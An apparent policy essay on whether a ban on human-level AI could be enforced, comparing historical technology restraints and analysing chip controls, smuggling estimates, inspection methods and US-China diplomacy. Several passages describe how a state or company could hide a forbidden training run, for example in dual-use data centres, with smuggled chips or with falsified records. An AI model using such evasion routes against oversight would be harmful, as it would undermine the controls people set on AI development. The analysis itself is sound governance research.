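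*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the increase in nuclear construction costs after 1976 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Builders needed more of this work partly because safety rules multiplied and sometimes changed during construction, and partly because they had started with incomplete designs. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* notes that the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of bad management.

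The history therefore fits Heninger's account of gradually tightening regulation better than Klee's account of a sudden backlash. Klee is still partly right, because the accident led to stricter rules and more public concern, and a glut of power stations around 1980 can't explain a 33-year gap. But permission to build didn't revive the industry by itself. By 2020 the estimated cost of the Vogtle reactors had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion, and the builders of two others in South Carolina had given up after spending $9 billion.

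Rules and costs stopped new reactor construction in the United States long after the technology had been developed. Utilities obeyed the rules because nobody can run a commercial reactor in secret. Older reactors still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987 and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023, while France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power and China is building many new plants.

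AI is now weakening this restraint on nuclear power. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the reform undermines nuclear safety to serve AI. CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable* finds that technology companies will pay extra for reliable power. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is restarting.

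### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

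No law backed the request, but Berg later wrote that everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with guidelines. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scher and colleagues point out that the guidelines still prohibited the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In July 1976 the guidelines became the basis of American rules that bound anyone who received federal research money.

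Some researchers later broke the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with altered cells without his university's approval. He lost research grants and his post as department head.

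*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that careful controls need not hold back progress, and quotes Berg as saying that 33 years of experiments had produced no reported hazard to public health. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as the feared dangers did not appear, and by 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

The moratorium is a good precedent for pausing AI but not for preventing it, because it lasted seven months and the scientists who called for it wanted to resume work. A rival who ignored it would have gained a few months' lead on some papers while risking a career that depended on public grants. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so a government can't restrain them by withdrawing a grant.

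### Human reproductive cloning

Nobody has produced a verified human clone in the three decades since Scottish scientists created Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Shortly after they announced her birth in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. Many countries banned it outright, including Britain, where a 2001 law set a maximum of ten years in prison for placing a cloned embryo in a woman.

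The rules against human cloning have gaps. The United Nations adopted a declaration against it in 2005, but the declaration isn't binding. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, although some states forbid it and the Food and Drug Administration says that anyone attempting it would need the agency's permission. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but they failed in the Senate, where members disagreed about whether to also ban creating cloned embryos for medical research. A similar dispute over scope could prevent a ban on superintelligence from passing.

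A few people have claimed to have broken the norm against human cloning. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never offered proof.

Of these technologies, human reproductive cloning is the best evidence that law or ethics can stop a technology, but few people wanted it. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and cloning is dangerous for the child. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Medical researchers had wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, but from 2007 they could make similar cells from ordinary human skin. Without the bans, somebody might have tried to clone a person, but probably not with billions of dollars in funding.

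### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA so that the child can pass the change on. CRISPR, developed in 2012, made such editing cheap and fairly easy. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create a baby this way until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. China's 2003 guidelines already forbade implanting altered embryos but set no criminal penalty.

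In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. According to Chinese investigators, he had raised the money himself and forged the ethical approval. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but nobody warned the public. The children had little to gain from the editing, because only their fathers had HIV, and clinics can prevent transmission from father to child without editing genes.

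Scientists around the world condemned He. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China then made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but Russian health officials called this premature and he didn't go ahead.

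The norm against gene-edited births failed to prevent the first ones but has so far kept them from becoming common. It may not last. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had renounced them in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention, helped to oversee it, and then secretly expanded its own programme.

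Much of the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons took place under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian producer of vaccines and drugs. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave no inspectors the right to check.

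Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force and 13 years after the leak.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied while constraining bad actors. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, did not constrain the Soviet Union, which may even have found it easier to deceive its rivals because they had stopped competing. The countries that complied still lost very little, because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war. By contrast, a state that secretly built human-level AI could use it every day for research,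 hacking and military planning without revealing that it had broken a treaty.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons in 1945 but have slowed their spread. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Nine states have the bomb today, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. This means that 68% to 74% of the programmes ended without a weapon, which is a remarkable success for non-proliferation.

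States can also easily leave a treaty that restrains them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares several arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state can withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

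### How AI compares

The table compares these technologies as they were when people tried to restrain them.

| Technology | Gain from going ahead | Capable actors | Cost of entry | Visibility of a breach | Substitute | Does one success make it permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year, widely spread | Large utilities | Billions per plant | High | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | No, each plant takes years to build |
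| Recombinant DNA | A few months' lead in research | Dozens of laboratories | An ordinary research budget | Low | Older methods in biology | Largely, once others know the method |
| Human cloning | Small | Many skilled laboratories | A specialised laboratory | Low until someone reports a birth | IVF and donors | No, each birth needs a new attempt |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Many skilled laboratories | A specialised laboratory | Low until someone reports a birth | Usually, embryo screening | No, each birth needs a new attempt |
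| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Most industrial states | Low for a small programme | Low | Other weapons | Partly, since skills and germs survive |
| Nuclear weapons | Security and status | Dozens of states | Billions | Tests are visible, early work less so | Protection by a nuclear ally | Partly, since each bomb needs rare material |
| Human-level AI | Possibly trillions of dollars a year | A handful of companies and states | Over a billion dollars at present | High for the building, low for its purpose | People and narrower AI | Probably, since others can copy it |

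The most serious difference between AI and the technologies that were stopped is the size of the gain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds no perfect precedent for a halt to AI, because most comparable technologies had modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful before the point where progress must stop. Heninger estimates that replacing coal with cheaper nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save about $16 billion a year in direct costs. Amodei puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion, and one per cent of that is $600 billion, almost 40 times the saving from nuclear power.

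Maas lists features that made past restraint easier, including a long wait before any profit, control by a single institution, and public dislike. In 2022 he judged that AI had these features only weakly or not at all. Public dislike of AI has since grown a great deal in the United States. But developers already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models that fall short of human level, and this revenue pays for the next models.

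A rise in costs like the one in the nuclear industry would not necessarily stop human-level AI either. Rules and other problems made American reactors nine times as expensive over about a decade. If the computation needed for a given level of AI keeps falling threefold each year, better algorithms would offset a ninefold rise in the cost of training within two years. Regulation would have to keep raising the cost threefold each year, or slow the research itself, which Heninger expects a long pause to do.

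Restrictions on reactors also slowed the technology's progress because builders had fewer chances to learn from building them. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* leaves open whether this would apply to AI, since developers might improve dangerous systems even with little public use.

Some lessons do suggest that regulation could prevent human-level AI. The same essay notes that people blame regulators who approve something harmful, but seldom blame those who reject something good. This makes regulators cautious, even when caution costs society billions. An AI agency with the power to refuse permission would face the same incentive, and the department that Sanders and Casar propose would have that power.

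### One breach, or one copy

He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment produced three children, but it didn't make a fourth easier to produce. Anyone who tried would still need a willing couple, a skilled laboratory and nine months of pregnancy, and would risk prison.

Software, by contrast, can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief with a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in under half an hour. Running it takes advanced chips, but its developer would have plenty. The 290,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10^27-operation training run can together perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. If a human-level model needed 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to work at a person's speed, as Aguirre estimates for GPT-4, the developer could run roughly 12,000 to 120,000 copies as soon as training ended.

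Scher and colleagues cite the American rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996 as a precedent for restricting research. The precedent is discouraging because the rules did not stop PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, from quickly spreading abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case, and by then nobody could have recalled the copies.

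The danger from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so a rule that stopped nearly everyone was a success. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case regulation as effective as that on nuclear power would still be inadequate. If breaches of a ban happened at random about once a decade, which would be a good record for a norm on gene editing, the chance of no breach would be about 37% (e^−1) over ten years and 5% (e^−3) over thirty.

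### Large facilities

AI could have far fewer breaches than gene editing. He Jiankui needed only a small team and equipment that many laboratories own, so his university could plausibly say it hadn't known. A frontier training run needs a data centre, which is much harder to hide. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that production of the necessary chips is concentrated in dozens of advanced factories. In this respect, AI is closer to nuclear power, where secret construction is practically impossible. If the visibility of data centres cut the rate of breaches to one a century, the chance of thirty years without one would rise to 74%.

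The advantage lasts only as long as dangerous AI needs such facilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running them. Enforcing limits would then depend on finding many small sites, as it does with biological weapons.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell what a large data centre is for. AI Impacts points out that people can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but that a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme for years in institutes that also made vaccines, and a state could similarly hide a training run in a data centre that also runs a search engine.

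## Whether a ban could be enforced across companies and countries

Inspectors can't test a model for human-level ability until a developer has trained it, so to enforce a ban they have to monitor something needed for training. Most plans start with chips, because ideas and software can easily cross borders unnoticed, while chips are physical objects that must be made, shipped, housed and powered.

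### Where the chips come from and who has them

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Hindustan Times' *The chip war behind Nvidia's Jenson Huang scandal* reports that Chinese companies can't yet match any of the three. The chips also need very fast memory and a packaging process that joins their parts together. *AI Chip Components*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks both as critical inputs. A government that controls any of these steps can limit how many chips anyone gets.

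Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. If the US government wanted to stop either developer, it could therefore order a few cloud companies to cut off that developer's access.

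*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses making cloud companies enforce the rules and points out that they can restrict access to their services. But these companies have a conflict of interest, because Google trains frontier models itself, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in developers that rent computing power from them. Inspectors would also have to look beyond the well-known companies, since the leading developers use only part of the world's AI chips.

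### What inspectors could check

An inspector has to find out where the chips are and then what they are computing. Most of the methods researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 help much more with locating chips than with determining what they compute.

| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by chip makers and sellers | Large purchases and unusual buyers | Usable now, since sellers keep records | Resale through intermediaries |
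| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared site | Needs a law and an agency but little new technology | Chips that nobody declares |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large buildings, substations, cooling equipment and heavy electricity use | In use for other purposes | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips and some forbidden training | Counting chips is possible now, but checking their work needs more research | Sites that nobody suspects |
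| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Works now where the law protects them | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

A chip registry is useful mainly because inspectors can compare it with other records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and every sale updates the entry. Comparing records might reveal discrepancies like the one at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators could start with that gap of about 50,000, though it doesn't prove that the chips went to China.

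The registry would have to be extremely accurate. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, companies have sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s since 2022. If the registry missed 1% of that, the equivalent of 200,000 H100s would be unaccounted for. A developer who gathered all of those chips in one place could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about five months.

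Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal a site with 200,000 chips, which would need 280 megawatts on the earlier assumption of 1.4 kilowatts a chip. But 2,900 chips, enough for a run of 10^25 operations in 100 days, would need only 4 megawatts, about as much as a large factory or hospital. The 16-chip groups that Scher and colleagues want to monitor would need about 22 kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect. Even large sites take work to find from public information, and Epoch AI's public map of frontier data centres still covers a minority of the world's AI computing power. Governments have better satellites, however, and can demand records from electricity suppliers.

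Working out what a declared data centre is doing is harder. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires continuous checks on site, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic that don't need access to the chips' contents. These measurements can help distinguish training from serving customers, because training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step, while serving customers splits the work among small groups of chips. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because from outside, a model practising tasks looks much like one answering customers.

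When inspectors can't tell, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would be secure but very expensive, so owners would have a strong reason to accept better monitoring. Some proposals would restrict the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests altering them after manufacture so they can run existing models but are useless for training. This would probably require new software on the chips, stronger security and operating licences, and inspectors would have to trust that the owner couldn't reverse the change.

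Inspectors also need permission to enter sites that nobody declared. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a member that suspects cheating can demand a "challenge inspection". No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, which is a discouraging precedent. An accusation strains diplomatic relations, and a government may prefer not to reveal how it learned of a site. Routine inspections avoid that problem because nobody has to make an accusation first. The International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance equipment.

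Whistleblowers can expose a secret training run without any equipment. If 500 people know about the run and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 92%. With 50 people, it is about 22%. Fear could make these chances far smaller. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff and stayed hidden for so long that each person's yearly chance of reporting it was probably nearer to one in 100,000. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would have about a 0.5% chance of exposure in a year.

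Several mediocre detection methods can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If four methods each had a 50% chance of finding a secret project, and their failures were independent, at least one would find it 94% of the time, slightly above the 90% needed to deter cheating in the earlier race example. But a state that can silence its engineers can usually also falsify its electricity records and keep inspectors out, so the methods would tend to fail together.

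### Chip export controls as a test

No country has enforced a limit on AI training. The nearest real test is the United States' use of export controls since October 2022 to try to keep its best AI chips out of China, though it is an imperfect test because the rules kept changing. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, the government tightened the limit in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. The government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, but relented in July. It later approved sales of the more powerful H200 to some Chinese customers.

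The controls on manufacturing equipment seem to have worked best. ASML says it has never sold one of its most advanced machines to a customer in China. There are very few of these machines, each is enormous, and buyers need ASML's engineers to keep them running.

Chips are small and valuable, and people have smuggled them in large numbers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Later estimates, which Epoch AI compares, convert the chips into H100-equivalents:

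| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI calculated its total in two ways. First, it collected indictments and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch's second method closely follows the one CNAS used, and ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure.

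The largest unknown is how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those really reached China and investigators had noticed half of all smuggling, the true total would be about 300,000. If they had noticed only a tenth, it would be about 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and bases its central guess of 25% partly on evidence about tax evasion.

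Trade statistics offer a separate check on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A government that wanted to hide its purchases could easily stop publishing such figures.

Even the low estimate of 290,000 chips would be enough for one developer to complete a training run of 10^27 operations in 100 days. But the chips arrived over two years and went to many buyers, some of whom ordered a few hundred at a time. A developer who needed all of them in one building would be much easier to detect than a dealer handling a few crates.

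### What the prosecutions reveal about enforcement

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a Californian maker of AI servers, and two other people with diverting servers to China. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers under false pretences and sent them on, and that the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive auditors. If so, inspectors who count machines also need to check that they work.

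The indictment gives a firm figure of only $510 million for servers that reached China in April and May 2025. In a smaller case that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 H100 chips are believed to have reached China. Mediafax's *Cum folosesc firmele chineze cipurile Nvidia fără să le cumpere* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told senators he thinks smuggled computers containing his company's chips exist, and added that no company can stop the smuggling by itself.

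Enforcement also requires a willing government. Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed in October 2025, and the US Commerce Department was examining whether the company had helped Chinese firms evade US export controls. The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence* cites a New York Times report that the department then halted its inquiry. The US government would have to enforce a ban on human-level AI against companies worth trillions of dollars.

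Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the amount rented. The cloud companies don't publish the figure, and there is no sign that they give it to the American government. If the government doesn't know how much its main rival rents from companies subject to American law, it is far from being able to verify compliance with a treaty.

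A rule released on 16 November 2026 begins to close this gap. Suppliers of American AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer working alone with 750 chips would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

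The rule uses several of the methods in the table above. Data centres must check who owns their customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if one refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. American companies that receive chips in five countries with a high risk of smuggling must report monthly. Malaysia, one of the five, will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

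The rule even covers chips exported from America long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts using already installed chips to serve a restricted customer. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A law against large training runs could cover most of the world's data centres in the same way, because nearly all of them depend on American technology.

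The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency behind it used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export law, and had supported a bill to extend the agency's authority. A company that loses customers may therefore challenge the rule in court. A ban that relied on the same powers would have the same weakness unless Congress passed a new law.

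### How far the controls have slowed China

The controls have left Chinese developers short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1% by 2028. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

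They have slowed China's models much less. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which by a simple calculation should delay China's models by about a year. Suppose that both countries' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that new capacity has grown since 2024, and that better algorithms make each operation three times as useful each year. Each country's effective computing power would then grow 7.5-fold a year, so China would reach the current American level in about a year. That is twice the six months that Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to need.

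Chinese developers may have done better than the calculation suggests because they learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models, and because American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Chinese developers have also used some chips they were not supposed to have. Mediafax cites a report that DeepSeek developed a model with thousands of chips that people had taken apart abroad and brought into China. A White House adviser has said that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, used top Nvidia chips in Thailand.

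It is also hard to know how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so the present gap alone doesn't show how much they slowed China down. American companies have more capital and would probably have led anyway.

A shared ban would be easier to enforce than these controls in one important way. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers there can advertise them openly. If China joined a ban, its police would look for hidden chips too, so developers there would have to hide from their own government. The controls are a better guide to what would happen if China refused to join.

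### How a compute threshold weakens

Even perfect control of chips would not keep a fixed computation threshold effective, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in three years a run of 10^25 operations could do what takes 2.7 × 10^26 today. If they become six times as efficient each year, the same run could do what takes about 2.2 × 10^27.

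| Years from now | Equivalent today of a 10^25 run, at threefold progress | At sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^28 |

A regulator could keep the rule equally strict by lowering the threshold, but it would have to watch many more people. To offset three years of threefold annual progress, it would have to forbid runs that cost about $520,000 in chip rental instead of $14 million. With sixfold annual progress, the threshold would fall to about $65,000, which some university departments could pay.

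The physical signs would also shrink. After five years of threefold annual progress, a developer could match today's 100-day run of 10^27 operations with about 1,200 chips and 1.6 megawatts, instead of 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts. That is fewer chips than smugglers moved in the case that ended in a plea deal, and the site would look like any other medium-sized building. Newer chips would make the site smaller still.

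Estimates of this progress differ for several reasons. Researchers don't agree on what counts as the same capability, and a method that halves the computation needed to predict text may do less for long, practical tasks. Some estimates count only better training, while others include better data or techniques that let a finished model do more computation before it answers. Some inventions help large models much more than small ones, so experiments on small models can miss them. The leading companies also no longer publish most of their methods, so outsiders have to rely on old data. Small differences in the estimated rate have large effects. The computation needed falls 2.8-fold in a year if it halves every eight months, but 5.3-fold if it halves every five.

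A ban might slow this progress too. Researchers test whether an idea works at scale in large runs, which a ban would forbid. Investment in the research would probably also fall, as Heninger argues. If a ban halved the pace, so that a threefold improvement took two years instead of one, a run of 10^25 operations three years from now would match one of about 5.2 × 10^25 today. That would make the regulator's job much easier. But companies probably have improvements they haven't used yet, and existing AI models can help find more.

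### Open-weight models

A ban on training wouldn't remove the copies of models that people have already downloaded. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put open-weight models between about three months and a year behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. The gap changes with every release, but it has been short enough that any group with suitable chips could build on a model close to the frontier.

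Training such a model further costs much less than training one from scratch, and inspectors would find it hard to enforce the draft agreement's limit on further training when it is done on small groups of chips.

Open-weight developers might also advance more slowly if the leaders stopped, even if their lag is short, because they have learned a great deal from the leaders' published ideas and products. After a halt, they would probably catch up with the last closed models and then have to make further advances on their own, with fewer chips. A government that banned large training runs but let companies publish their existing frontier models would lose much of the benefit of this slowdown.

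### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would have to agree on any ban that covered most of the world's AI computing power. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi created a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, Trump's term for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, and that the next exchange was due by November.

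Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. But the published terms contain no limits on training, no inspections and no shared count of chips, all of which even a very modest treaty would need.

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He also opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology, though he admitted that it had "some bad elements". His position rules out an international authority with power over American data centres. The same day, he and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That agreement limits how armies use AI but doesn't stop them from building it.

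China publicly supports regulation more. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and at the September summit he said the leading AI powers had a responsibility to develop it "for good". Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasts this emphasis on oversight with Washington's wish to keep its lead. However, Xi hasn't proposed a halt, and a country that is behind in AI loses little by recommending caution.

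China's treatment of chip imports is better evidence of what it wants. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China again in 2025, China restricted its companies from buying them. In early 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for Chinese customers when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's approval, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A government that wanted human-level AI as soon as possible would have let its developers buy every chip they could. China seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers. That puts it in less of a hurry to build human-level AI, but once it no longer needs foreign chips, other countries will be unable to stop its developers by withholding them.

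People disagree about how the export controls affect the chances of a treaty. Wiblin thinks stronger controls and action against smuggling would improve America's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty. Huang has argued that restrictions will push Chinese developers to build their own alternatives. He has an obvious commercial interest, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has become China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Both could be right, in which case American leverage is greatest now and will shrink.

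Other governments have made stronger statements. In September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). In November, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on secure technology supply chains (Hindustan Times, *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*). Countries that can jointly protect a supply chain could also use it to enforce a limit on AI, but these countries want to keep supplying each other with chips.

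### Whether a national ban stops the work or moves it

The effect of a national ban depends on which country passes it and whether that country also controls chips. If the European Union banned large training runs, the leading developers would lose little, because they do most of their training elsewhere. Mistral would have to stop or leave. The EU could also ban the sale of these models in Europe, but a developer could give up European sales and finish the work in another country.

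An American ban would matter far more, since it would cover 72% of the world's AI computing power. If the chips could still go abroad, though, the work would probably follow within a year or two. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips made in the next twelve months will have 1.5 times the power of all those now in use. Sales would fall if American demand disappeared, but foreign buyers could still replace the lost computing power quickly, and some researchers would go to work for them.

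If the United States banned the training and also withheld its chips, most countries could not get enough chips elsewhere. The November rule shows how the United States might reach foreign data centres. China would be the exception because it has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, its own chip industry and an established smuggling trade. Its developers could still surpass the last American models, though more slowly than American developers would have. A Chinese ban without an American one would be less effective, because the leading American developers would carry on.

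If both countries joined, the ban would directly cover about 82% of the computing power, and the remaining countries get nearly all their advanced chips from suppliers that the two could pressure. It would then be very hard for a private company to secretly train a model at today's frontier scale. The two governments could do so much more easily, because each controls its own inspectors, power companies and police. To check that the other was complying, each would need to send experts into sites that the other considers vital to its security.

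## Delay compared with prevention

Even a ban that some government can secretly break may delay human-level AI for years. The length of the delay depends on how close human-level AI is when the ban starts, how much the ban slows progress and how long it lasts. To prevent human-level AI, the ban would also have to stay in force permanently.

### What slower growth in computing power would do

Most of the stricter proposals work by limiting computing power, so their effect depends on how much AI progress needs it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a model that measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of OpenAI's systems and the computing power the company used for research and training had both grown at steady exponential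 rates for years.

In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing power for experiments, and more slowly as good ideas get harder to find. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computing power used for experiments, A increases at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency are therefore both proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon does too. If companies keep hiring researchers as fast as before, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

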